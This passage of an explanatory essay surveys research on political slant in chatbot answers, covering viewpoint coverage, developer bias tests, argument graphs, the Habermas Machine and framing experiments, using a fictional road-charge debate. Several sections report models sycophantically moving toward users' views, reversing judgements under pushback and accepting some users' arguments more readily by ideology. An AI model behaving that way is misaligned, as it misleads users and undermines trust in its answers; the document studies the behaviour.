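Each of the three answers reports two of the eight findings. Two findings appear in none of the answers, so even a reader who compared all three would miss them.

The tally doesn't show that an omission is unfair, because some findings matter more than others. The source also has its own frame. The city wants the charge, and its study doesn't cover shops in the centre, so a faithful summary would leave them out too. When a user asks a chatbot for its view of the charge, there may be no single document to compare the answer with.

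### Ratings from people on opposing sides

Another approach is to ask readers whether an answer seems slanted. In 2025, Westwood and colleagues asked Americans whether models' responses favoured Democrats or Republicans. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead sorted people by their position on each issue, since plenty of Americans hold conservative views on one issue and liberal views on another. To define a neutral answer, they first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. From those that remain, they choose the one that the two sides approve of most equally.

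In the study, 7,434 participants each read four answers, on four of 20 issues, without knowing which model had written them. The questions came from Reddit posts, some of them angry. Each model gave its default answer, and GPT 5.4 also wrote answers that argued for only one side and "balanced" answers with a paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue.

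| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

On average, liberals liked four of the five default answers more than conservatives did. Grok's default scored almost evenly, but both sides preferred the balanced answer, so an equal score does not by itself make an answer good. The averages also hide reversals on school vouchers and on protecting hate speech as free speech, where most of the defaults did better with conservatives.

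On average, people rated a one-sided answer that took their own side about as fair as the balanced one, with a gap of 2% at most. Fairness ratings from one side alone are therefore almost useless as evidence of slant, and the evidence is the difference between the two sides' ratings. Some people also object to balance itself. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

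Ratings depend on what the raters know. If neither supporters nor opponents of the road charge have heard about the ring road, both groups can approve of an answer that omits it.

### Coverage and validity

Counting viewpoints measures omission more directly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) set out two formulas for this in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Let *H* be the set of viewpoints that people hold on a question and *M* the set of viewpoints in the model's answer. *M* ∩ *H* is then the set of viewpoints in both.

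> Coverage = number of viewpoints in *M* ∩ *H* ÷ number in *H*
>
> Validity = number of viewpoints in *M* ∩ *H* ÷ number in *M*

Suppose a survey of the fictional city finds six viewpoints on the road charge:

- Introduce it to speed up traffic (30% of residents).
- Introduce it to clean the air near schools (15%).
- Introduce it, but exempt low earners (15%).
- Reject it because it would hit low-paid drivers (20%).
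- Reject it because it would push pollution on to the ring road (10%).
- Try a lower charge for a year and then review it (10%).

The congestion answer supports only the first view, so its coverage is 1/6 and its validity is 1/1. The last column below shows the number of residents whose view appears in the answer.

| Answer | Coverage | Validity | Residents represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion answer | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 30% |
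| Congestion, fairness and air-quality answers together | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 65% |
| Twenty positions, including all six | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 100% |
| A cautious answer recommending a one-year trial | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 10% |

The answer with twenty positions shows why coverage should be measured together with validity. A model can reach full coverage by listing every position it can generate, including ones that nobody in the city holds. It may also get credit more than once for the same view by rewording it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more perspectives and found that simple matching could link several of a model's sentences to the same human view. They therefore matched each sentence to at most one view, and each view to at most one sentence, so that a second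 paraphrase earned no credit.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of people's viewpoints were covered by AI models' answers. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. The study's 1,208 American participants wrote down their opinions, voted on one another's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented their views. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Across 60 questions, the models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints. Combining the best of all eight raised coverage to only 69%.

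Poole-Dayan and colleagues then compared coverage with Westwood's slant ratings for the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, meaning that models with higher coverage tended to be rated as more slanted. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two were unrelated, so this is weak evidence of a pattern and needs a larger test.

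The road charge shows how such a pattern could arise. Supporters and opponents would both find little bias in the cautious answer, because a one-year trial gives each side something. But that answer would leave out the views of nine in ten residents. An answer that covered all six views would include three that support the charge and two that oppose it, and an opponent who counted them could call it slanted.

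The conflict is not inevitable, though. The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested gave arguments from both sides and still won nearly equal approval. But they covered only those two sides, and a two-sided answer on the road charge could easily omit the ring road or the exemption for low earners. Stray and colleagues also point out that adding viewpoints never lowers a coverage score, although it makes an answer longer and can lose some readers' approval.

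### How models flatten long debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human writers on 195 New York Times debates, in which invited contributors answered the same question in short essays. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of those from five leading models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

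The models' ordinary essays had fairly high validity, since 77% of their main arguments matched one that a human had made, but low coverage of the human arguments. When Kim and colleagues asked for essays that were as varied as possible, coverage rose and validity fell. A typical model then recovered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, while 48% to 60% of its own arguments matched a human one.

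Both figures depend on a small reference set of about five human writers per debate, so an argument that none of them made may still have many supporters. Editors also presumably want the contributors they invite to differ, which would make the human essays more varied than a random sample of public opinion. These biases affect the size of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the five models came from different companies and still repeated one another.

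A related test, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer includes. Answers included fewer claims when the user revealed a belief, which is a form of sycophancy.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. On border policy, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the strongly conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A GPT-5 model then grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults:

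- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

Of the forms of bias OpenAI measured, uneven coverage is closest to slanted framing. OpenAI reported bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and scores about 30% lower for GPT-5. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on emotional ones, and strongly liberal questions had the most effect. When bias occurred, uneven coverage was among the three most common forms.

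OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. The total includes responses on all subjects, including recipes and code, so the figure is of little use for judging answers to political questions. The test also left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources can add slant.

Anthropic published a paired test in November 2025. It uses pairs of prompts with opposite political leanings to check whether the two answers are equally good, whether they engage with opposing perspectives, and how often the model refuses (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). The aim is to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or outperformed its competitors on this test.

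Claude models graded Anthropic's test of political bias, so Anthropic repeated part of it with GPT-5 as the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. So two capable graders can apply the term "even-handed" differently.

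Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude 5.5 models scored 99% for even-handedness. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. The machine-run site tested two of the models on 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge model from another company rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This is consistent with a high score but cannot confirm 99%, since a model with a true rate of about 90% could plausibly pass all 36. The site's repeated tests found stronger signs of uneven treatment in GPT-6 Luna, the model that often changed sides in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues.

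Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests consider only the American liberal–conservative divide and use no human raters. A model could also do well on one task but not on another, for example by writing equally good essays for both parties but favoring one when pressed to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports a test of nearly 500 American election races in which researchers told models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the developer interface used in the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Only an audit of the live product can settle that objection.

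### Every measure has a baseline

The main objection to all these methods is that each presupposes a baseline, and no baseline is neutral. The choice of country alone can change the result. In August 2026, KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reported a Washington Post test in which leading models consistently favoured left-leaning arguments on American controversies. Two months later, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) described an analysis of about 148,000 texts on 107 issues that compared six models with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Five of the six usually landed near the middle, and only Grok stood out. The two tests also used different tasks, but an answer in the centre of Swedish politics can easily be on the left of American politics, and neither country's centre is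 inherently the right baseline.

The other baselines are open to the same challenge. Coverage depends on who supplied the list of viewpoints and who decided which were reasonable. Fu and colleagues trained their models on machine-generated perspectives that people then reviewed. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, and even those did not score zero. Axios reported that Anthropic acknowledged "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Stray and colleagues accept that neutrality has to be defined by its purpose, which for them is to keep an information source that both sides trust. Someone who thinks one side is wrong has little reason to accept that goal.

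The usual reply is that a comparison can show that answers differ without showing which one is right. Paired tests are best suited to this limit because they require no agreed midpoint. People still have to decide which questions form a fair pair, and some differences are justified, as when the evidence for one side is weaker. But those decisions are visible, and an opponent can propose a different pair and run the test again.

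Suppose the drivers' charity asked a chatbot about the road charge 100 times, calling it a "clean-air charge" in half the questions and a "driving tax" in the other half. Low wages came up in 10 of the 50 "clean-air charge" answers and 40 of the 50 "driving tax" answers. The parents at one of the six schools could repeat the count and get much the same result, even though they care more about exhaust fumes than wages. Neither group could learn from the count whether 10 was too few or 40 too many. The charity would have to argue that low wages belong in the answer whatever the user calls the charge, and the company would have a specific pattern to defend or correct.

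## What happens when a user objects to the framing?

A resident who finds the congestion answer one-sided can say so in the next message, which is much quicker than running a hundred paired questions. The chatbot will often agree, perhaps apologise, and write something closer to what the resident seems to want. This may not fix the problem. If the resident complains about the cost to low-paid drivers, the new reply may be the fairness answer, which also omits the ring road. A neighbour who complains that the fairness answer ignores traffic may get the congestion answer.

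This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to move towards the view its user expresses. Developers train chatbots to satisfy users' preferences, and *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this training may predispose models to converge on a user's position.

### Who moves in an argument with a chatbot?

Jiang and colleagues recruited 266 Americans and gave each one a disputed question, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants read a statement opposing their view. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. In half of these debates, the chatbot had personal information about the participant, including their occupation, attitude to AI and written opinion on the question.

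| Group | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the chatbot's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The averages on this five-point scale count movement in either direction, including people who just answered a little differently the second time. A fair test of the chatbot's influence therefore compares the chatbot groups with the statement group, and neither differed reliably from it. The chatbot's own stance moved much more than participants' did. With the standard version, the average gap between person and chatbot halved, from about 3.5 points to 1.7. The chatbot mostly ended up nearer the middle and did not change sides.

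Participants noticed the gap closing but underestimated how much it closed. The quality of their arguments seems to have mattered little. The chatbot shifted after 41% of messages that reasoned step by step, 40% of those that told a personal story and 40% of those that appealed to emotion. When one participant said selling location data felt dystopian, the chatbot took up the concern even though the message contained no new facts.

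GPT-4o began each debate in that experiment in an assigned role, so some of its movement may have been a return to its usual position rather than sycophancy. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, avoided this problem by having simulated users argue both sides of the same topics. They tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese and counted a model as sycophantic on a topic if its final position followed whichever side the user took. The median rate was 50% when the user kept asking for the model's opinion and 79% when the user argued a side for five turns without asking. A single mild objection would probably have less effect, because the simulated users had instructions to increase the pressure at every turn.

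Nogueira and colleagues also cite Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models reversed their judgements when a user pushed back, but judged correctly when they saw both arguments side by side. A resident might therefore learn more by pasting the answer and the objection into a new conversation, without saying which is theirs, than by continuing to argue in the old one.

### Why automatic agreement is uninformative

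Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are slanted by some agreed measure, and that a user objects to all of them. The chance that an answer was slanted, given that the chatbot agreed with the objection, follows from Bayes' rule:

> P(slanted | agrees) = P(agrees | slanted) × P(slanted) ÷ P(agrees)

If the chatbot agrees with 90% of objections whether or not the answer was slanted, its agreement leaves the probability that the answer was slanted unchanged, at 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. If it agrees with 90% of objections to slanted answers but only 30% of objections to fair ones, it agrees 60% of the time overall, and its agreement raises the probability to 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75. A refusal to agree would then lower the probability to one in eight.

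A chatbot therefore needs to be able to reject an objection. Stray and colleagues found that some people object to balance itself. If such a person calls an answer biased and the chatbot removes the paragraph giving the opposing view, the answer becomes more slanted.

Agreement is also misleading if it depends on who is objecting. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org as conversations with a model, and ran almost 150,000 more with simulated users. They mainly measured how often the model accepted or amplified the user's argument.

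In the rebuilt debates, the models had accepted the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing users and 15.5% of right-wing users by the last turn. Left-wing users may just have defended positions that the models already favoured, so the researchers also made simulated users of each political type argue both sides of 62 propositions. With the position held fixed and other differences adjusted for, the gap shrank to 13.6 percentage points. The models also accepted more arguments from users who sounded like experts (51.2%) than from those who sounded poorly informed (41.2%).

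However, the users who defended the same position gave different reasons. In the paper's example, a left-wing user opposes a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user opposes it because it extends the power of the state. The models may have been reacting to those reasons rather than to a guess about the user's politics. Either explanation is a problem for someone contesting a frame, because they want the answer to include their reasons.

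The bias also depends on the training text. When Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of one small Qwen model on political articles from Wikipedia, the left-wing advantage was 13.1 points. When they used matching articles from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, the two sides were nearly even, with a right-wing advantage of 1.2 points. A developer's choice of text can therefore change whose objections succeed. The study did not test the leading commercial models.

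### Objections that enter a calculation

Some researchers have tried to give an objection a definite effect by computing the conclusion with a fixed formula instead of leaving it to the model. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base score between 0 and 1. The arguments form a graph in which each one supports or attacks the claim or another argument, and the formula computes the claim's strength from the graph and the scores. A user can edit the graph by changing a score or adding an argument.

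The formula, called DF-QuAD, first combines all the supporting arguments into one number, *S*, and all the attacking arguments into another, *A*. For arguments with strengths *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the combined force is:

> 1 − (1 − *x*₁) × (1 − *x*₂) × … × (1 − *x*ₖ)

With no arguments, the force is 0. If the claim's own base score is *b*, its final strength is:

> *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*S* − *A*) if support is greater
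>
> *b* − *b* × (*A* − *S*) otherwise

An argument with its own supporters or attackers goes through the same calculation first. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), which uses the same rule, notes that a fixed graph with fixed base scores always gives the same result. A chatbot may reply differently to the same complaint.

For example, the claim that the city should introduce the road charge might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. The model might list two supporting arguments, faster buses (0.6) and cleaner air in the centre (0.5), and one attacking argument, the cost to low-paid drivers (0.7). These give the claim a strength of 0.55. Freedman and colleagues accept a claim when its strength is above 0.5, so the system would recommend the charge.

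A resident now adds the missing fact that pollution would rise along the ring road. This new argument has a base score of 0.4, and it could attack the claim itself or only the argument about cleaner air. In the second case, that argument's strength would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

| Graph | Support (*S*) | Attack (*A*) | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 |
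| Ring road attacks the claim | 0.80 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.49 |
| Ring road attacks the air-quality argument | 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51 |

The objection has a visible effect in both cases, but it reverses the recommendation only if it attacks the claim directly. Both ways of placing the objection are defensible. The resident and the city can see in the graph that they disagree about one arrow. They would learn less from two differently worded answers.

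Freedman and colleagues prove that adding or strengthening an argument against a claim can never raise the claim's strength, and that adding or strengthening one in favour can never lower it. This guarantees only the direction of any change, so an edit may have no effect. For example, if one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, adding or strengthening another cannot raise the combined support.

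The scores are the weak point. In the reference system of *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses similar graphs, the agent that writes an argument also assigns its base score, and the resulting strengths are not calibrated probabilities. For factual claims, researchers can check whether the final verdicts are right. With GPT-4o on medical claims, the best version of the argument system was 83% accurate, compared with 85% for asking the model directly. No comparable check could show that the ring road should score 0.4 rather than 0.5, yet 0.5 would have overturned the recommendation under either placement, since even the second placement would then give exactly 0.50, which is not above the threshold.

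An edit to one graph also helps only one user. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system in which many cases share the same graphs. The researchers tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. ArgEval builds a general graph for each treatment from clinical guidelines, then removes the arguments that do not apply to a particular patient. After finding errors in one patient's recommendations, the researchers adjusted the scores for one radiotherapy treatment and clarified two descriptions the system used to judge whether surgery was suitable. Across 360 invented patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference labels rose from 80% to 88%.

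The researchers made these edits themselves and have not yet tested the system with users. They could confirm that the edits were improvements by using labels based on an oncologist's advice. For the road charge, a shared graph would let the drivers' charity change the answer everyone in the city receives, and there would be no reference labels for checking whether that answer should change.

Someone would therefore have to decide which edits to accept. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the organisation responsible. The person may object that a fact is wrong, that a similar case went differently or that the decision conflicts with a value. The two then take turns answering with a stronger argument, and the first who cannot do so loses. The representative can therefore refuse an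 objection with reasons, which a sycophantic chatbot cannot do. But the organisation's rules largely settle which arguments count as stronger, and no such rules exist for how much to emphasise bus times.

### Criticising a draft together

The Habermas Machine relies on a group's approval instead of a fixed ranking of arguments. Google DeepMind researchers built it to write statements that people with different views can endorse, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with it in which 5,734 people in Britain, typically in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

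Each person first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank these themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements and holds another simulated election, and then the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

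The simulated election makes this very different from objecting to a chatbot, because a revision that pleases one critic but puts off the other four will probably lose.

The criticisms made the statements more popular with the group. In three sets of experiments with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever they had worked on or seen last, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that did not receive them. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that did not. In a better-known result, people preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, but the human in that comparison had no critique round.

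Critics can also gain more than their share of influence. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minority views more than a proportional share of the weight. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the discussion. The parents at one of the six schools would welcome it if they were outnumbered in a discussion of the road charge.

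*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own account of deliberation, which does not treat consensus as the goal. On a contested question, the statement everyone can accept may be the cautious one-year trial, which was few people's first choice. Participants also answer the question the organisers set. A group asked whether to introduce the charge can criticise every sentence of the draft, but it will still vote on the charge, not on alternatives such as running more buses.

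### Asking, reframing and revising

AI-Voyager, which Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues introduced in November 2026, applies a similar idea to the laws and policies that govern AI. Its library holds 3,653 versions of bills, strategies and other documents. Readers can ask a chatbot about a document and open the passages it cites. They can also reframe the explanation by choosing one of five "lenses", such as Civilian, Policymaker or AI Developer. The lens changes the emphasis but not the source document. Users can also rewrite a bill and publish their proposed changes for others to discuss.

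In the study, 24 people aged 18 to 24 explored two American bills, one on automated hiring and one on health chatbots. They had the lenses for one bill and only a general explanation for the other. Afterwards, with the AI hidden, they said aloud what they would change or clarify. Most asked how the rules would work in practice, including who would enforce them, which companies they covered and how the licensing process would run. Few objected on ideological grounds.

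Most participants preferred having the lenses because it helped them reach more issues in less time, but some saw drawbacks. One said that working without the lenses "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more", and another worried that ready-made perspectives would sort issues into categories and restrict thinking. The researchers asked everyone to try several lenses, so the study cannot show how often people would reframe an answer unprompted.

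Citations reassured participants more than they prompted checking. One participant said that citations let a reader cross-check the sources, then added, "I have not checked the sources here." A careful reader who did check could confirm that the bill supports a sentence, but would not learn from the citation which other clauses the answer left out.

The chatbot's suggested questions also shaped what people objected to. One participant followed a suggestion about a rule that companies keep data for 60 days, wondered what happened to the data on day 61, and later proposed clarifying the point. That was a good question, but a system that suggests questions has some control over which complaints people think of. A resident who is offered three questions about traffic might never raise the ring road.

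### What remains of an objection

These designs leave different records behind, and the records determine who else can take up a complaint.

| Design | What an objection can change | What the system records | Who can see the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | The next reply | The conversation | The user, and the company if it looks |
| Argument graph for one case | One conclusion | The edited argument or score, and the new result | Anyone the user shows the graph to |
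| Shared argument graph | Later conclusions for other people | A lasting edit to the common graph | Anyone who can inspect the graph |
| Habermas Machine | The group's statement | Written criticisms and rankings | The critic and the organisers, while other members see the revised statement |
| AI-Voyager | A draft of the law | Saved versions and published proposals | Other users, if the reader publishes |

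The Habermas Machine keeps criticism private, which protects critics from group pressure but also prevents other members from answering the criticism or adding to it. AI-Voyager instead lets readers publish, although the study did not test that feature and the system does not yet have a channel to the institutions that write the laws. An ordinary chatbot offers the least to third parties. The ring-road residents cannot see that forty other people have already made the same complaint, and the company may not know either unless it collects those conversations or has a separate complaints channel.

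## Does showing other perspectives change people's conclusions?

The remedies described so far mostly depend on a user objecting. A resident who has never heard about pollution on the ring road cannot complain that the answer about congestion left it out. A chatbot could instead show other perspectives before anyone complains. Experiments suggest that this changes people's conclusions, usually modestly. But most of the experiments measured whether opinions changed, not whether people judged the issue better.

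### Four ways to show another view

The simplest design is a broad answer by default. Whatever words the user chooses, the chatbot covers several positions on a contested question.

A button can offer another view on request without changing the first answer. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose a "devil's advocate button" for every post on a social network. Pressing it could bring up existing posts or articles that take another view, generate a counterargument with AI, or notify volunteers who have signed up to defend that view. Volunteers and the people who summon them could rate each other, and the platform would restrict anyone who was disrespectful.

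A chatbot can also argue against whatever the user says. Or a service can give each position its own chatbot or labelled speaker, so that none of them has to change sides.

All four designs need a set of perspectives. The model can generate them itself, which takes little effort, but models tend to flatten debates, as the New York Times comparison showed. Developers can instead collect views from people through surveys, public comments or published articles. For the road charge, a developer could start with the city's consultation responses and ask the model only to group and summarise them.

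The developer then has to check the list. Each factual claim needs a source, such as the city's study. Supporters of each position should recognise the summary as their own view, and the list should neither omit real positions nor include invented ones. The order also matters, because a reader in a hurry may stop after the first paragraph. The developer could randomise the order or alternate between sides.

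Developers can skip nearly all of this. The broad chatbot in the largest study of the subject had a single instruction to be balanced and cover pros, cons and multiple perspectives.

### What happens when two frames compete

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) explain why a second frame might help. They argue that by mostly showing people one frame or none, earlier experiments exaggerated the importance of framing in real politics, where people often hear from both sides. They ran experiments with adults and students on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. For each issue, they prepared a strong and a weak frame on each side. A strong frame here is one that people find persuasive, whether or not its argument is sound.

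A strong frame moved opinion when people saw it alone. When people saw two opposing strong frames, average opinion tended to stay near where it would have been without either. When they saw a strong frame opposed by a weak one, opinion usually moved toward the strong one. The quality of the frames mattered more than how often people saw them.

A small model shows how this could work. Suppose a resident judges the road charge on two considerations, traffic and fairness, and scores it +4 on traffic and −4 on fairness. Their opinion is the average of the two scores, weighted by how much each consideration matters to them at that moment:

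> Opinion = (weight on traffic × 4) + (weight on fairness × −4)

A frame leaves the scores alone and changes the weights. The weights below are invented.

| What the resident reads | Weight on traffic | Weight on fairness | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The congestion answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | +1.6 |
| The fairness answer | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.6 |
| Both answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
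| The congestion answer and a feeble version of the fairness answer | 0.65 | 0.35 | +1.2 |

The last row matters most for design because adding a weak opposing view makes an answer look balanced but leaves most of its slant in place.

Cancelling out is also an average effect across readers. A low-paid driver and a bus passenger who read both answers might move in opposite directions, each giving more weight to the consideration that affects them. Competition between two frames also doesn't make readers weigh a consideration that both frames omit, so the resident still gives the ring road no weight after reading both answers.

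### How a question narrows its own answer

In ordinary politics, rival campaigns supply the competing frames. But Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found in 21 studies with 9,906 participants that people who ask a chatbot a question often supply the frame themselves. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review, in *Should AI Disagree with You?*, that people bring preconceptions to a search and put them into the question, not necessarily on purpose.

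The researchers asked 768 people what they believed about six subjects, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and what they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated whether each search term leaned one way. Between 9% and 34% did, depending on the subject, and the lean tended to match what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed.

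Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned participants opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After searching Google, the two groups held different beliefs on all six subjects, with gaps ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check the caffeine finding, the researchers assigned different search terms but secretly showed everyone the same results. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the search results had caused the gap, not typing a slanted phrase.

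The information people search for can affect their behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for the benefits of caffeine then chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

People can reach different conclusions depending on how a chatbot was queried, even when its answers mention the other side. Leung and Urminsky had 774 people read replies from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to one of two opposite queries. The replies included the opposing view. For example, the one about the benefits of caffeine included a warning that too much could cause insomnia, restlessness and a fast heartbeat. Readers of the opposite replies still ended up about half a standard deviation apart on petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, and they also differed reliably on caffeine.

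Entman's point about scattered opposing facts likely explains this, since an answer that lists benefits and ends with a caution is still mainly about benefits. The experiment did not vary the length or position of the caution, so it cannot confirm this explanation. GPT-3.5 is also very old now, but the paired tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues show that the wording of a question still changes the answers of much newer models.

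Narrow search terms help people's existing beliefs persist, but in one experiment most of the persistence seemed to have other causes. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people for their beliefs about caffeine, then had half of them search in their own words and half search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own words, those who began one point more positive about caffeine ended up 0.64 points more positive. With the broad search, the figure was 0.55. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64.

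### Correcting the user or correcting the answer

If narrow questions are part of the problem, one solution is to get people to ask better ones. Searching more did not help by itself in a study of 130 people. The final beliefs of those who searched twice correlated at least as strongly with their original beliefs as those of people who searched once (0.73 compared with 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance).

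A more specific prompt worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Half first had to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. The gap between the two search groups on the belief scale was 1.67 points without this prompt and 0.87 points with it. Leung and Urminsky describe the efficacy of such prompts as limited, but this one removed nearly half of the effect. It also demanded more of people than the general warnings about bias discussed earlier, because they had to imagine a specific alternative search.

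The other solution is to broaden the answer without changing the question. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that looked ordinary but let them control the results. In the first test, 333 people searched for the health effects of caffeine in their own words. The search engine showed each person results for their own term, for risks, for benefits, or for both risks and benefits. People who saw both held beliefs between those of people shown only benefits and people shown only risks. Those who saw results for their own terms were about as negative about caffeine as people shown only risks.

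Three further tests compared ordinary results with broader ones:

| Subject | People | Ordinary version | Broader version | Average belief, ordinary → broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking ability | 770 | Search results for the person's own term | Results giving positive and negative views | 3.28 → 3.88 |
| Caffeine | 193 | Search results for the person's own term | Those results alternating with results on risks and benefits | 4.22 → 4.72 |
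| Age and thinking ability | 793 | A chatbot told to give the most relevant and accurate answer | A chatbot told to give a balanced answer with several perspectives | 3.40 → 3.98 |

Higher numbers mean more positive beliefs about caffeine or about how thinking changes with age. The chatbot comparison is the most useful one for AI answers. Both versions answered the person's own question in about 250 words, so length does not explain the 0.58-point difference between them. That difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the gap between readers of Shu and colleagues' liberal and conservative history summaries.

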